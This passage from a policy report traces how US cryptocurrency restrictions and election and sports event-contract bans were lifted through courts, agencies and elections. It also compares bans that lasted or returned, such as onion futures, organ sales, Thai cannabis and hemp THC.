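Gensler's SEC had also been suing the exchanges. It argued that many of the tokens they listed were securities under a 1946 Supreme Court test, which covers money invested in a common enterprise with the expectation of profit from other people's efforts. An exchange listing such tokens had to register with the SEC, and the companies complained that there was no workable way to do so. In July 2023 a federal judge rejected part of the SEC's theory in a case against the payments company Ripple. Other judges largely accepted the theory, and the suits continued.

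Donald Trump had called bitcoin a scam in 2021 but campaigned in 2024 on ending the crackdown, and he took office on 20 January 2025. The next day the SEC's acting chair set up a task force to rewrite its policy. On 23 January the SEC withdrew accounting guidance that had made it expensive for banks to store customers' coins. On 27 February it dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American exchange, which had lasted less than 21 months. It dropped its cases against Kraken in March and Binance in May. That spring, bank regulators withdrew their requirements that banks get permission before starting cryptocurrency activities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, changed its position on event contracts. In September the SEC adopted general listing standards, so new cryptocurrency funds that met them no longer needed individual approval.

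All this happened without any change to the statutes, so the securities laws still contain the definition that Gensler relied on. The SEC dismissed the Coinbase case permanently and cannot bring the same claims again, but a later commission could sue over new conduct or tighten the listing standards.

Congress gave one part of the industry firmer protection with the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Issuers need a licence, must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of tokens, and may not pay interest to holders. Once the act takes effect, no later than 18 January 2027, it will generally be illegal to issue a stablecoin in the United States without a licence. Stablecoins had circulated freely for a decade, so the act moved them from unregulated to licensed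 and created a new prohibition for anyone who does not qualify.

A broader measure, the CLARITY Act, would settle which tokens are securities and which agency oversees the rest. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, 11 short of the 60 votes needed, with every Democrat and four Republicans opposed (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026)). Democrats said its ethics rules were too weak (Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*), at a time when the president's family had its own cryptocurrency businesses. One of the four Republicans, Thom Tillis, changed his vote only for procedural reasons. The other three worried about the bill's effect on community bank lending.

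### Courts, the election and campaign money

| Restriction | Start | End | Length | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's bank cut-off | April 2018 | March 2020 | 1 year 11 months | Court ruling |
| Nigeria's bank cut-off | February 2021 | December 2023 | 2 years 10 months | Agency decision |
| Pakistan's ban | April 2018 | April 2026 | 8 years | Statute |
| Bolivia's ban | May 2014 | June 2024 | 10 years | Agency decision |
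| American spot bitcoin funds | July 2013 | January 2024 | 10 years 6 months | Court ruling, then agency decision |
| SEC case against Coinbase | June 2023 | February 2025 | 1 year 9 months | Non-enforcement |
| China's restrictions | December 2013 | In force | 13 years so far | None |

Courts made the most difference in India, where the central bank and the government both opposed the industry and the exchanges had no other remedy. In the United States, the Grayscale ruling came before the election and changed the vote of a hostile chair, so Trump's victory did not cause the funds' approval. But the commission that took over in 2025 would almost certainly have approved them anyway. If so, the lawsuit brought approval forward by only a year or two after a wait of more than ten, though nobody suing in 2022 could have counted on the election result.

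It is harder to credit the courts with ending the SEC's lawsuits. The SEC had won several important rulings, and the judge in the Coinbase case had let most of it proceed, but the SEC dropped that case five weeks after the inauguration. When a restriction depends on an agency's discretion, an election can end it faster than any of the national bans in the table ended.

Campaign money is the hardest of the three to measure. According to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article sharply hostile to the industry, industry groups spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 cycle, and had spent $206 million on the 2026 midterms by mid-September, more than any other corporate interest. In 2024 the money helped defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee. The GENIUS Act then passed the Senate in June 2025 with 18 Democratic votes, which fits the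 view that senators had taken note.

The vote on the CLARITY Act is a fair test of that view, because most of the same senators were voting and the industry was spending more. No Democrat supported the bill. Even Jon Ossoff, who faced re-election in Georgia within weeks, voted against it, as did Susan Collins, a Republican in a close race in Maine. Davis-Diver argues that the industry's threats were mostly empty, because it tends to back candidates who are going to win anyway. If so, its record of backing winners is weak evidence of its power. The two bills also differed in substance, and by 2026 the Trump family's ventures had made it politically riskier for a Democrat to vote for the industry. Money probably helped put both bills on the agenda, but it could not outweigh a partisan objection or local banks' worries.

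Donations could also have influenced policy through the election, since cryptocurrency executives and companies gave heavily to Trump's campaign and inauguration. Their effect is hard to isolate because the donations, Trump's change of mind and the growth in the industry's customers coincided, and there is no similar election without the donations for comparison.

The CLARITY Act will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless the Senate passes it first (Daodu 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new version would need Democratic committee chairs to take it up. Until Congress acts, most of the industry's 2025 gains depend on the policy of a commission whose majority the next president can replace.

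## Election markets and the reclassification of betting as trading

Before October 2024, Americans could bet on elections with official tolerance only on two academic websites with low limits. That changed without a vote by legislators or the public. A licensed exchange said it was selling a financial contract, and a federal judge held that the regulator had no power to block it. By early 2025, the same exchange was selling contracts on the Super Bowl in every state, including those that forbid sports betting.

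### A bet written as a contract

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, only if a stated event happens. Suppose contracts on one party winning the Senate trade at 60 cents. One trader pays 60 cents for "yes", another pays 40 cents for "no", and the exchange holds the dollar until the result comes in. Buying "yes" makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 60 percent, so the price serves as a rough forecast. If the party wins, a dollar's worth of "yes" contracts returns $1.67, the same as a dollar bet with a bookmaker who offered the same chance without a margin. But a bookmaker sets the odds and usually takes the other side of the bet, whereas traders on an exchange set the price among themselves and can sell before the event, and the exchange makes its money from fees.

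American law treats betting and trading very differently. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over futures trading, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended that authority to swaps. Dodd-Frank defines swaps to include payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An exchange registered with the CFTC doesn't need advance permission to list a new contract. It can certify that the contract follows the rules and list it the next business day.

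Dodd-Frank also included a "special rule" that lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC has named by regulation. Congress did not define "involve" or "gaming". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) found only one discussion of the special rule in the legislative record, a short exchange between two senators. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl "would be used solely for gambling".

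The CFTC's 2011 regulation went further than the statute. It barred exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the named activities, and did not mention a public interest finding.

Congress can also ban futures trading on a particular subject. In June 2010 the CFTC approved futures on films' box-office receipts. Dodd-Frank, passed a month later, excluded those receipts from the definition of a commodity, as an earlier law had excluded onions. Nobody traded the contracts.

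### Wall Street brokers and academic exceptions

Betting on elections is much older than these laws. From the years after the Civil War until about 1940, brokers around Wall Street openly took bets on presidential races, and newspapers printed the odds. New York law prohibited the bets, and the trade depended on the law not being enforced. In 1916 bettors staked well over $100 million in today's money on the race between Woodrow Wilson and Charles Evans Hughes. The trade faded as New York legalised betting at racetracks, the city cracked down on bookmakers, and opinion polls gave newspapers another forecast to print.

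When election markets returned, they again relied on official tolerance, this time in writing. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against the recipient if it meets certain conditions. The letter does not change the law, and the staff can withdraw it. CFTC staff issued one in 1992 for the Iowa Electronic Markets, which business professors at the University of Iowa run for teaching and research, and replaced it with a fuller one in 1993. The 1993 letter limits how many people can trade at once and how much each can risk.

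PredictIt, a project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, received a similar letter in October 2014. In August 2022 the staff withdrew it and told the site to close within months. Traders and academics sued, and a federal appeals court kept PredictIt open while the case continued. In July 2025 the staff issued a new letter that let an American non-profit take over the site. PredictIt had nearly closed because agency staff changed their minds, although the other tolerated market had run undisturbed for three decades.

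### Nadex and Polymarket

The North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) was the first regulated exchange to try election contracts. It certified contracts on which party would control the House and the Senate, and on who would win the 2012 presidential race. The CFTC opened a review in January 2012 and prohibited the contracts on 2 April, and Nadex did not sue. The CFTC reasoned that gaming means gambling and that people gamble on elections. It also found the economic effects of an election too unpredictable for the contracts to be useful for hedging (insuring against a loss), and feared that the contracts could harm the integrity of elections.

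For the next decade, no exchange listed election contracts. In December 2020, an exchange called ErisX certified contracts on professional football games. It offered them only to businesses with a commercial interest in the games, such as licensed bookmakers wanting to offset lopsided bets. ErisX withdrew the contracts in March 2021, a day before the CFTC's deadline. A commissioner later revealed that the staff had drafted an order prohibiting them.

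Polymarket, founded in 2020, ran event markets in cryptocurrency without registering as an exchange. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million and made it close the markets that broke the rules, and the company shut out American customers. It continued abroad, where traders put more than $3 billion into its market on the 2024 presidential race. Federal agents searched the founder's home a week after that election, but the government closed its investigations in July 2025. The same month Polymarket bought a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence. The purchase gave it a legal way back into the American market without a court ruling or a new statute, and the agency cleared its return in November 2025, three years and ten months after the fine.

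### Kalshi's case, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Kalshi, a New York company registered as an exchange since 2020, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them on 22 September 2023. It said the special rule applied because buying the contracts amounted to gaming, as buyers staked money on other people's contests, and involved unlawful activity, as many states ban betting on elections. The agency then found the contracts contrary to the public interest, partly because they could reward people for spreading false information about a race.

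Kalshi sued on 1 November 2023. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the company in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024). She reasoned that a contract "involves" war or assassination when its payout depends on a war or an assassination, and she read the word the same way for gaming and unlawful activity. On the CFTC's reading, buying the contract could itself be the forbidden activity. Since many state laws define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event, that reading would have put nearly every event contract under the special rule and made the list of specific activities pointless.

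The remaining question was whether an election is itself gaming or a crime. The judge took gaming to mean playing games, or playing them for stakes, and found that an election is neither gaming nor illegal. She cancelled the CFTC's order without considering whether the contracts were in the public interest, because the agency could consider that only for contracts involving activities listed in the statute.

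According to the law firm Paul Hastings, Kalshi launched the contracts at once but had to pause them within hours, when the appeals court temporarily blocked the ruling. The court lifted the block on 2 October. In *KalshiEX LLC v. CFTC* (2024), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously found the agency's warnings about manipulation and election integrity speculative, and said it could return if it had concrete evidence. Kalshi reopened its election markets immediately, a month before the presidential vote. Its co-founder Tarek Mansour said such markets were legal, "Officially. Finally." Legal Sports Report's *US Election Betting Back With Kalshi After Stay Denied* replied that this was not entirely true yet, since the CFTC's appeal was still pending.

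After the change of administration, the CFTC asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and the court did so on 7 May 2025 without ruling on the merits. One district judge's opinion is therefore still the only ruling on whether an election counts as gaming under the special rule.

### The ban that never took effect

While the lawsuit was pending, the CFTC had also tried to settle the matter by regulation. In May 2024 it proposed to declare every contract involving a listed activity contrary to the public interest, and to define gaming to include elections. A new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the unfinished rule in February 2026, asked the public for ideas in March, and published a replacement proposal in June. In that proposal the agency also repudiated the 2012 Nadex order, calling its reasoning incorrect.

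Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the agency approved its final rule on 4 December 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so in February 2027 at the earliest. It says a contract involves a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines the payout. Even then, the CFTC has to examine the particular contract and find it contrary to the public interest before prohibiting it. According to freewritings.law's *Sports speculation and the public interest* (2026), the June proposal put election results outside the special rule, and the final definition of "involve" suggests the same result.

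The CFTC has been tightening its marketing rules at the same time. On 3 December it proposed restrictions on "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed payments to influencers, credit-card deposits and displaying prices as betting odds.

### Sports contracts in fifty states

Exchanges tested the law with election contracts, but sports became their main business. In December 2024 Crypto.com, which had bought Nadex, listed contracts on the Super Bowl, and Kalshi followed in January 2025. Both certified their own contracts, and the CFTC allowed the trading. Kalshi advertised itself as the "first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", according to the Nevada federal court's opinion in a later case. This was a change from the election case, in which Kalshi told Judge Cobb that a contract on the Kentucky Derby or the Super Bowl would involve gaming.

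By December 2025, about 1.55 million accounts were trading roughly $6 billion of sports contracts a month, or nearly $3,900 per account, according to figures Gayed takes from the final rule. Customers could trade from Texas, California and Utah, where no bookmaker has a licence, and the exchanges paid no state betting tax. DraftKings and FanDuel, which had spent heavily on ballot campaigns and lobbying to enter those states, opened their own prediction-market apps.

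Sports betting took more than three years to reach half the states after the Murphy decision. Event contracts brought it to all of them at once, because a federal registration covers the whole country. If the courts accept that these contracts are legal, the time legalization took to spread between states is zero. But the legislatures of states with bans never agreed to the change, and many of those states have gone to court.

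### Federal exchanges against state gambling law

Kalshi and the CFTC argue that federal law preempts state gambling law for sports contracts. Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on registered exchanges, and both say a contract on a football game is a swap because the result has economic consequences for broadcasters, advertisers and host cities. The CFTC adds that Congress created the agency in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules, some of which had treated futures trading as gambling. Murphy is little help to the states here, because the exchanges say their registration gives them the kind of private right that Justice Alito required for preemption.

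The states answer that gambling has always been theirs to regulate and that Congress would not have legalised sports betting nationwide in a financial reform act without saying so. The act's author said it was not meant to allow betting on the Super Bowl. The states also argue that the 2011 regulation on its face forbids gaming contracts, and that an exchange's certification of a contract does not mean anyone has found it lawful.

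In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Hendrick*, Judge Andrew Gordon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada lifted the injunction he had granted to protect Kalshi from the state's regulators, and called the company's reading of the statute strained. His main concern was that if a bet on a game is a swap, every licensed bookmaker in the country has been breaking federal law since Dodd-Frank took effect, because the act requires ordinary customers to trade swaps on a registered exchange.

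The CFTC has tried to remove these objections. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency issued a rule excluding licensed bookmakers' bets from the swap definition and proposed another that would include event contracts. This protects the bookmakers, but it makes the same wager a swap or not depending on who sells it. The CFTC also argues that because the special rule says it "may" prohibit gaming contracts, Congress must have expected it to allow some. Lincoln herself, who now has a consulting firm, wrote to the agency in April 2026 that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value".

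The states have the stronger argument about what Congress intended in 2010, but the text favors the exchanges, because the definition of a swap is extremely broad and the phrase "exclusive jurisdiction" is hard to read narrowly. Courts have split depending on how much weight they give to intent and to text.

### The divided appeals courts and Utah's charges

The Third Circuit, which had ruled against New Jersey throughout the Murphy litigation, did so again on 6 April 2026 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). It upheld an injunction that stops the state from enforcing its betting laws against Kalshi's sports contracts while the case continues. The majority followed the CFTC's account of the 1974 act. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, sided with the states in August. By November a third appeals court had ruled, and Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) described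 the split as two to one and growing.

The federal government has also sued states directly. Its case against Wisconsin, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, concerns the same dispute over whether sports contracts are swaps or illegal bets. In late October 2026 the CFTC sued Utah, which has no legal gambling, to stop it from enforcing its laws against Kalshi. A day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. Federal courts are generally reluctant to interrupt a state prosecution once it has begun, so the founders may have to argue preemption as a defence in Utah's courts.

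On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio and 38 other states supported the request, as did the National Football League, which was one of the leagues that sued New Jersey in *Murphy* (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). The Court's first list of new cases in October did not include it, which CDC Gaming's *No prediction market cases on first Supreme Court docket* (2026) described as unsurprising so early. On 9 November it was one of three pending petitions, which came from two circuits. Vladeck considers a Supreme Court ruling inevitable. A case accepted by about mid-January can usually be argued in the same term and decided by early summer. If the Court accepts a case later than that, the decision would probably come in 2028.

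### How settled the legality is

Election contracts are fairly secure under federal law. The CFTC has abandoned its appeal, disowned the Nadex order and approved a rule that favours the contracts. A later commission could try to restore the ban, but it would need a new rulemaking, which would probably take a year or more, and would then have to contend in court with Judge Cobb's reading of the law. Her opinion doesn't bind other judges, though they would have to take it into account.

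State law is the main legal threat to election markets, because many states prohibit betting on elections and the exchanges rely on the same argument against those laws as against sports betting laws. If the Supreme Court held that state gambling law applies to all event contracts, election markets could lose access to much of the country. A narrower ruling seems at least as likely. Control of Congress has clearer economic consequences than the result of a football game, so the justices could decide that sports contracts are not swaps and leave election contracts alone.

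The legality of sports contracts is unsettled. The case for it rests mainly on the CFTC's reading of a statute, and since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in June 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The CFTC's new definitions may therefore carry little weight in court. Congress could also intervene, as it did with box-office futures, but President Trump would have to sign the bill, and his eldest son advises both Kalshi and Polymarket.

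### Eleven months or twelve years

| Clock | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's lawsuit | November 2023 | October 2024 | 11 months |
| Kalshi's attempt, from its filing | June 2023 | October 2024 | 1 year 4 months |
| Ban age, from the Nadex order | April 2012 | October 2024 | 12 years 6 months |
| Challenge time, from the Nadex review | January 2012 | October 2024 | 12 years 9 months |
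| Federal tolerance of small markets | 1992 | October 2024 | 32 years |
| End of open betting in New York | About 1940 | October 2024 | About 84 years |

The eleven-month figure is accurate, but it measures only how long a lawsuit takes once a well-funded company has a licence, a final refusal to challenge and a sound reading of the statute. For most of the decade after 2012, nobody was trying to list election contracts on a regulated exchange, and Nadex chose not to sue, so the agency's reasoning went untested. Another exchange that sued in 2013 might have won sooner, although a judge at that time could have deferred to the CFTC on the meaning of "gaming". Like Colorado's six years for cannabis, the eleven-month figure applies only late in the process, so the challenge time of nearly thirteen years is the better guide for a new ban.

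The final step was also fast because the act lets an exchange list a contract unless the CFTC stops it. Kalshi could therefore open its markets as soon as the court cancelled the order. NORML and the bitcoin funds needed a regulator's approval, so their victories in the same appeals court only sent them back to the agency. Kalshi waited less than a day after the judge's opinion, and then three more weeks for the appeals court.

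## Bans that lasted and legal activities that were banned again

The five histories so far leave out bans that nobody has managed to lift and activities that became legal for a few years and then illegal again.

### Onion futures since 1958

The clearest example of a lasting ban, the one on onion futures, comes from the same statute that governs event contracts. In the mid-1950s onions were among the most heavily traded products on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, bought nearly all the onions in Chicago in 1955, then bet on a fall in the price and flooded the market. A fifty-pound bag that cost $2.75 in August 1955 cost ten cents the following March, less than the empty bag was worth. Ruined growers complained to Congress, and Gerald Ford, then a congressman from Michigan, sponsored a bill to ban onion futures. President Eisenhower signed it in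 August 1958.

The exchange sued and lost in 1959. The ban is now 68 years old, and no repeal bill has come close to passing. Economists who compared onion prices before and after the ban mostly found that futures trading had steadied prices or made little difference, but this had no political effect. The exchange found a more profitable product in pork bellies, and onion growers did not want the traders back, so almost nobody had a reason to spend money on repeal.

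### Gambling in Utah and Hawaii

Utah's constitution has forbidden the legislature to authorise lotteries or games of chance since statehood in January 1896. The legislature allowed betting on horse races in 1925 but banned it again two years later. A 1992 ballot measure to bring it back lost by about three to two. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most legislators belong, opposes all gambling. Residents who want to gamble can drive to Nevada or buy lottery tickets in Idaho.

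Hawaii's gambling ban predates its statehood in 1959. Legislators there introduce bills to legalize casinos, lotteries or betting in most sessions. In December 2020 the commission that manages land set aside for Native Hawaiians voted five to four to propose a casino on Oahu to pay for housing, but the governor opposed it and the legislature did not pass it. Police and social service agencies usually testify against such bills, and much of the tourist industry prefers to keep the islands' family-friendly image. Hawaii also has no neighbouring state where its residents could bet.

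### The sale of organs

Of these bans, the one on organ sales is the hardest to explain by a lack of demand. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, most of them for a kidney, and a healthy person can live with one kidney. In 1983 a Virginia doctor, H. Barry Jacobs, announced a plan to broker kidneys from paid donors, many of them from poor countries. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of October 1984, which made buying or selling an organ punishable by up to five years in prison. The World Health Organization has condemned the trade since the 1980s, and nearly every country prohibits it. Iran has permitted regulated payments for kidneys since 1988.

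For decades, economists have argued for paying kidney donors. Gary Becker and Julio Elías estimated in 2007 that paying each living donor about $15,000 would end the American kidney shortage. The End Kidney Deaths Act, first introduced in Congress in 2024, would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. It has not passed.

The main objection is that kidney sellers would be poor and would end up worse off. Evidence for this comes from India, where sales were common before a 1994 ban and continued illegally after it. Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, nearly all to pay debts. Their average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, and most of them still had debts. Supporters of payment reply, correctly, that this trade was unregulated and had dishonest brokers, but they are still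 asking legislators to trust a kind of market that exists only in Iran.

Organ sales also lack the commercial backers who usually push for legalisation. Bookmakers and cannabis growers could build a business in one state, or abroad, and then pay for campaigns elsewhere. No company sells organs legally, and patients on the waiting list are ill and seldom organise to demand legal sales. A federal appeals court narrowed the ban slightly in December 2011, when it ruled that the act does not cover bone marrow cells collected from the bloodstream, because the procedure resembles giving blood.

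### How the missing cases change the forecast

The table applies the formula from the first chapter, bans lifted divided by years in force, to four different lists.

| List of bans | Ended | Total years in force | Hazard per year | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five American bans from the earlier chapters | 5 of 5 | 111 | 4.5% | 36% |
| Those five plus onions, Utah, Hawaii and organs | 5 of 9 | 419 | 1.2% | 11% |
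| Four bans by Congress on kinds of futures or options | 2 of 4 | 153 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Eight absolute national cryptocurrency bans of 2018 | 3 of 8 | 60 | 5% | 39% |

The first list includes only bans that ended. It counts sports betting from 1992, cannabis from 1970 to licensed medical use, online poker from 2006, bitcoin funds from 2013 and election contracts from the 2012 Nadex order. Adding the four lasting bans cuts the chance of a ban ending within ten years by more than two-thirds.

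The second figure is no more trustworthy than the first. Onions, Utah, Hawaii and organs were added because their bans lasted, so the list now has two opposite biases, which may not cancel out. Adding more obscure bans that lasted could make the rate arbitrarily low.

A better list chooses cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. One such rule is to take the kinds of futures or options that Congress itself has banned, of which there are at least four. Congress banned options on the main farm commodities in 1936, and trading resumed in 1984 after a law signed in January 1983 lifted the ban. The same law banned futures on the shares of a single company, which began trading in November 2002. The bans on onion futures and on film box-office futures are still in force. With only two endings, the chance of a ban ending within ten years could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percent.

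The cryptocurrency list also includes cases regardless of outcome, but its central estimate is three times as high. The difference comes partly from chance and partly from the kind of ban. Governments banned cryptocurrency when it was new and little understood, while Congress banned onion futures after watching people trade them for more than a decade.

### Alcohol, 1920 to 1933

National alcohol prohibition is the standard example of an activity that went from legal to banned and back to legal. It followed an earlier attempt by the states. Maine adopted prohibition in 1851 and about a dozen states copied it within four years, but most of them had repealed or greatly weakened their laws by the end of the 1860s. The later campaign was better organised and sought a constitutional amendment. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect on 17 January 1920 and banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic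 drinks, but not drinking them.

The Twenty-first Amendment repealed national Prohibition on 5 December 1933, after thirteen years and ten months. This was about fifteen years after the main repeal group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, was founded in 1918. For most of that time repeal looked unlikely, because thirteen states could block any new amendment. As late as 1930, Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

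Enforcement of Prohibition had been weak and bootleggers violent throughout the 1920s, so those problems alone can't explain the timing of repeal. The Depression made the lost taxes and jobs matter far more, and the 1932 election gave Congress a majority for repeal. Congress sent the repeal amendment to special state conventions instead of the legislatures, where dry voters had more influence, and the conventions ratified it in under ten months. Repeal returned the decision to the states, and Mississippi, the last dry state, kept its ban until 1966.

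### Four openings that governments closed

Governments have also closed openings much younger than the alcohol trade was in 1920.

| Activity | Opening | Re-ban | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis in Thailand | June 2022, by ministerial order | June 2025, by ministerial order | 3 years |
| Hemp-derived THC in the United States | December 2018, by statute | November 2025, by statute, in force in stages from November 2026 | 6 years 11 months to the law, 7 years 11 months to its first effect |
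| Possession of hard drugs in Oregon | February 2021, by ballot measure | September 2024, by statute | 3 years 7 months |
| Online money games in India | April 2017, by court ruling | August 2025, by statute | 8 years 4 months |

**Thailand.** On 9 June 2022 the health ministry removed the cannabis plant from the list of narcotics. The minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, had campaigned on cannabis as a cash crop and said the change was for medical use. But parliament never passed a law to regulate the trade. Thousands of shops opened, many in tourist districts, under a patchwork of ministry rules on matters such as sales to minors. Complaints about teenage use and smuggling followed, and the larger party in the governing coalition promised to restrict cannabis to medicine.

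Anutin's party left the coalition in June 2025 over an unrelated scandal. Within about a week, the health minister from the larger party signed an order that limited sales of cannabis flower to people with a prescription. The order did not return cannabis to the narcotics list, and it needed no vote in parliament because legalization hadn't had one either.

**Hemp-derived THC.** The 2018 farm bill legalised hemp, which it defined as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Congress was thinking of fibre, seed and CBD, which is not intoxicating. But 0.3 percent of a four-gram gummy is 12 milligrams of THC, more than a serving contains at many licensed cannabis shops. The limit also did not cover similar compounds such as delta-8 THC, or THCA, which turns into THC when heated. Producers soon sold intoxicating drinks, vapes and sweets in petrol stations, including in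 states that banned cannabis. Collins, in *Federal Schedule III and State Cannabis Systems*, puts the market at $28 billion.

The spending law that ended the government shutdown on 12 November 2025 closed the gap. Senator Mitch McConnell, who had championed hemp in 2018, pushed for the change, and the Senate voted 76 to 24 against removing it. The new definition of hemp counts all forms of THC and allows no more than 0.4 milligrams per container of finished product, so a 10-milligram drink has 25 times the limit. Products over the limit become marijuana under federal law.

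The re-ban has only partly taken effect. NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) reports that products containing compounds the cannabis plant cannot make lost their legal status on 12 November 2026. Most of the other restrictions were due to start that day, but a law President Trump signed on 2 September delayed them until 11 December. Hasse (2026), in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, notes that government funding also runs out on 11 December, so Congress may have another spending bill to which it could add a delay.

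The future of the federal ban on hemp THC products is uncertain. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, reports that fourteen Republican senators wrote to Trump on 20 November to oppose any further postponement. A bipartisan bill introduced three days earlier, still in committee, would raise the THC limit to 1 percent and set a minimum age of 21. The industry says the ban would eliminate 95 percent of its products and over 200,000 jobs. Minnesota intends to keep allowing low-dose drinks and edibles under state law, and its regulator said in July that the federal government had not explained how it would enforce the ban. If federal agents don't enforce it in Minnesota, hemp drinks there will have roughly the status that adult-use cannabis has had in some states since 2012, sold legally under state law but banned under federal law.

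Oregon's Measure 110 won 58 percent of the vote in November 2020. From February 2021 it reduced the penalty for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin to a $100 fine, which a person could avoid by calling a health hotline, and the state redirected cannabis taxes to treatment. Under this report's definition of a first opening, this was a softer penalty rather than a legalisation. Few people called the hotline, the treatment money arrived late, and drug use on the streets of Portland became a national news story. By 2023 polls showed a majority for full repeal, and wealthy business owners were preparing a ballot measure. In 2024 large majorities in both chambers of the legislature voted to make possession a crime again from 1 September.

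Overdose deaths rose steeply during those years, but researchers disagree about the cause. One economic study attributed extra deaths to Measure 110, while two studies in medical journals found no link, the second after accounting for the arrival of fentanyl in the local drug supply. The evidence on deaths was unsettled when legislators voted, but the disorder was easy to see.

**India.** Indian courts have long held that laws against gambling do not cover games of skill. In April 2017 a high court applied this rule to Dream11, a fantasy cricket company, and online rummy and poker sites relied on it too. Several states passed bans, but high courts struck some of them down. The industry grew to hundreds of companies. From October 2023 the national government taxed players' deposits at 28 percent, which suggested that it had accepted the industry.

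In August 2025 India's Parliament instead took two days to pass a law that bans offering online games of skill or chance for money. The law punishes operators with up to three years in prison but does not penalize players. The government said that 450 million people were together losing about 200 billion rupees a year, and cited suicides, addiction and money laundering. The largest platforms stopped their paid games within days. Operators sued, and the Supreme Court took over their cases that September.

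### The votes in Massachusetts and Idaho

In November 2026, voters also decided on two measures to bring back restrictions. Massachusetts had legalised adult-use cannabis by ballot in 2016. Question 8 would have closed its licensed shops and ended home growing, but voters rejected it by 75.6 to 24.4 percent, according to NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026) reports that the two sides spent nearly $6.5 million. Most of the money for repeal came from the political arm of Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which is now fighting federal rescheduling in court.

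Massachusetts was the first state to vote on closing a licensed market that its own voters had created. NORML calls this the first time voters could reconsider legalisation, though Alaska's 1990 vote to recriminalise possession is arguably an earlier case. The Alaska vote undid a court ruling and closed no shops. NORML also takes the Massachusetts result as proof that support has grown since 2016, when about 54 percent voted yes. Some of that growth is probably real, but the questions differ, and a person who voted against opening cannabis shops may see no point in closing them ten years later.

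Idaho allows no cannabis, even for patients. House Joint Resolution 4 would have amended the state constitution so that only the legislature could legalise marijuana and other drugs. Legislators proposed it in response to a medical cannabis initiative, which then failed to collect enough signatures, according to NORML's *Idaho Rejects Effort To Ban Future Legalization Campaigns* (2026). With 36 of 44 counties reporting, more than 66 percent of voters had opposed the amendment, according to the unofficial count in Ratliff's *Proposal granting Idaho Legislature full control over drug legalization fails* (2026). The cannabis ban is unchanged, and voters can still lift it by initiative.

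On the same day, Nebraskans voted against extending betting to phones. Voters in all three states kept their existing rules, which fits a general preference for the status quo at least as well as any trend in opinion about cannabis or gambling.

### How common re-bans are

No state has reversed any of the legalizations covered in the earlier chapters. Since 1996, states have passed 39 medical cannabis laws and 24 adult-use laws and opened 38 new sports betting markets and six online poker markets, which together have been in force for about 1,000 state-years. If states reversed such laws at a rate of 0.3 percent a year, the chance of seeing no reversal in that time would be about 5 percent. Because states copy one another, the true upper limit on the reversal rate is somewhat higher. Montana came closest to a reversal. Its legislature voted to repeal medical cannabis in 2011, but the governor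 vetoed the bill. The legislature passed restrictions instead, which voters undid in 2016.

National moves to loosen restrictions are fewer and less secure. Uruguay, Canada, Germany and Thailand loosened their cannabis laws, and Thailand later reversed the change. None of the five countries that lifted a cryptocurrency ban or bank cut-off has brought it back. That is one reversal in nine cases, most of them less than ten years old. The count excludes hemp, Oregon and India, which are included here only because they were reversed.

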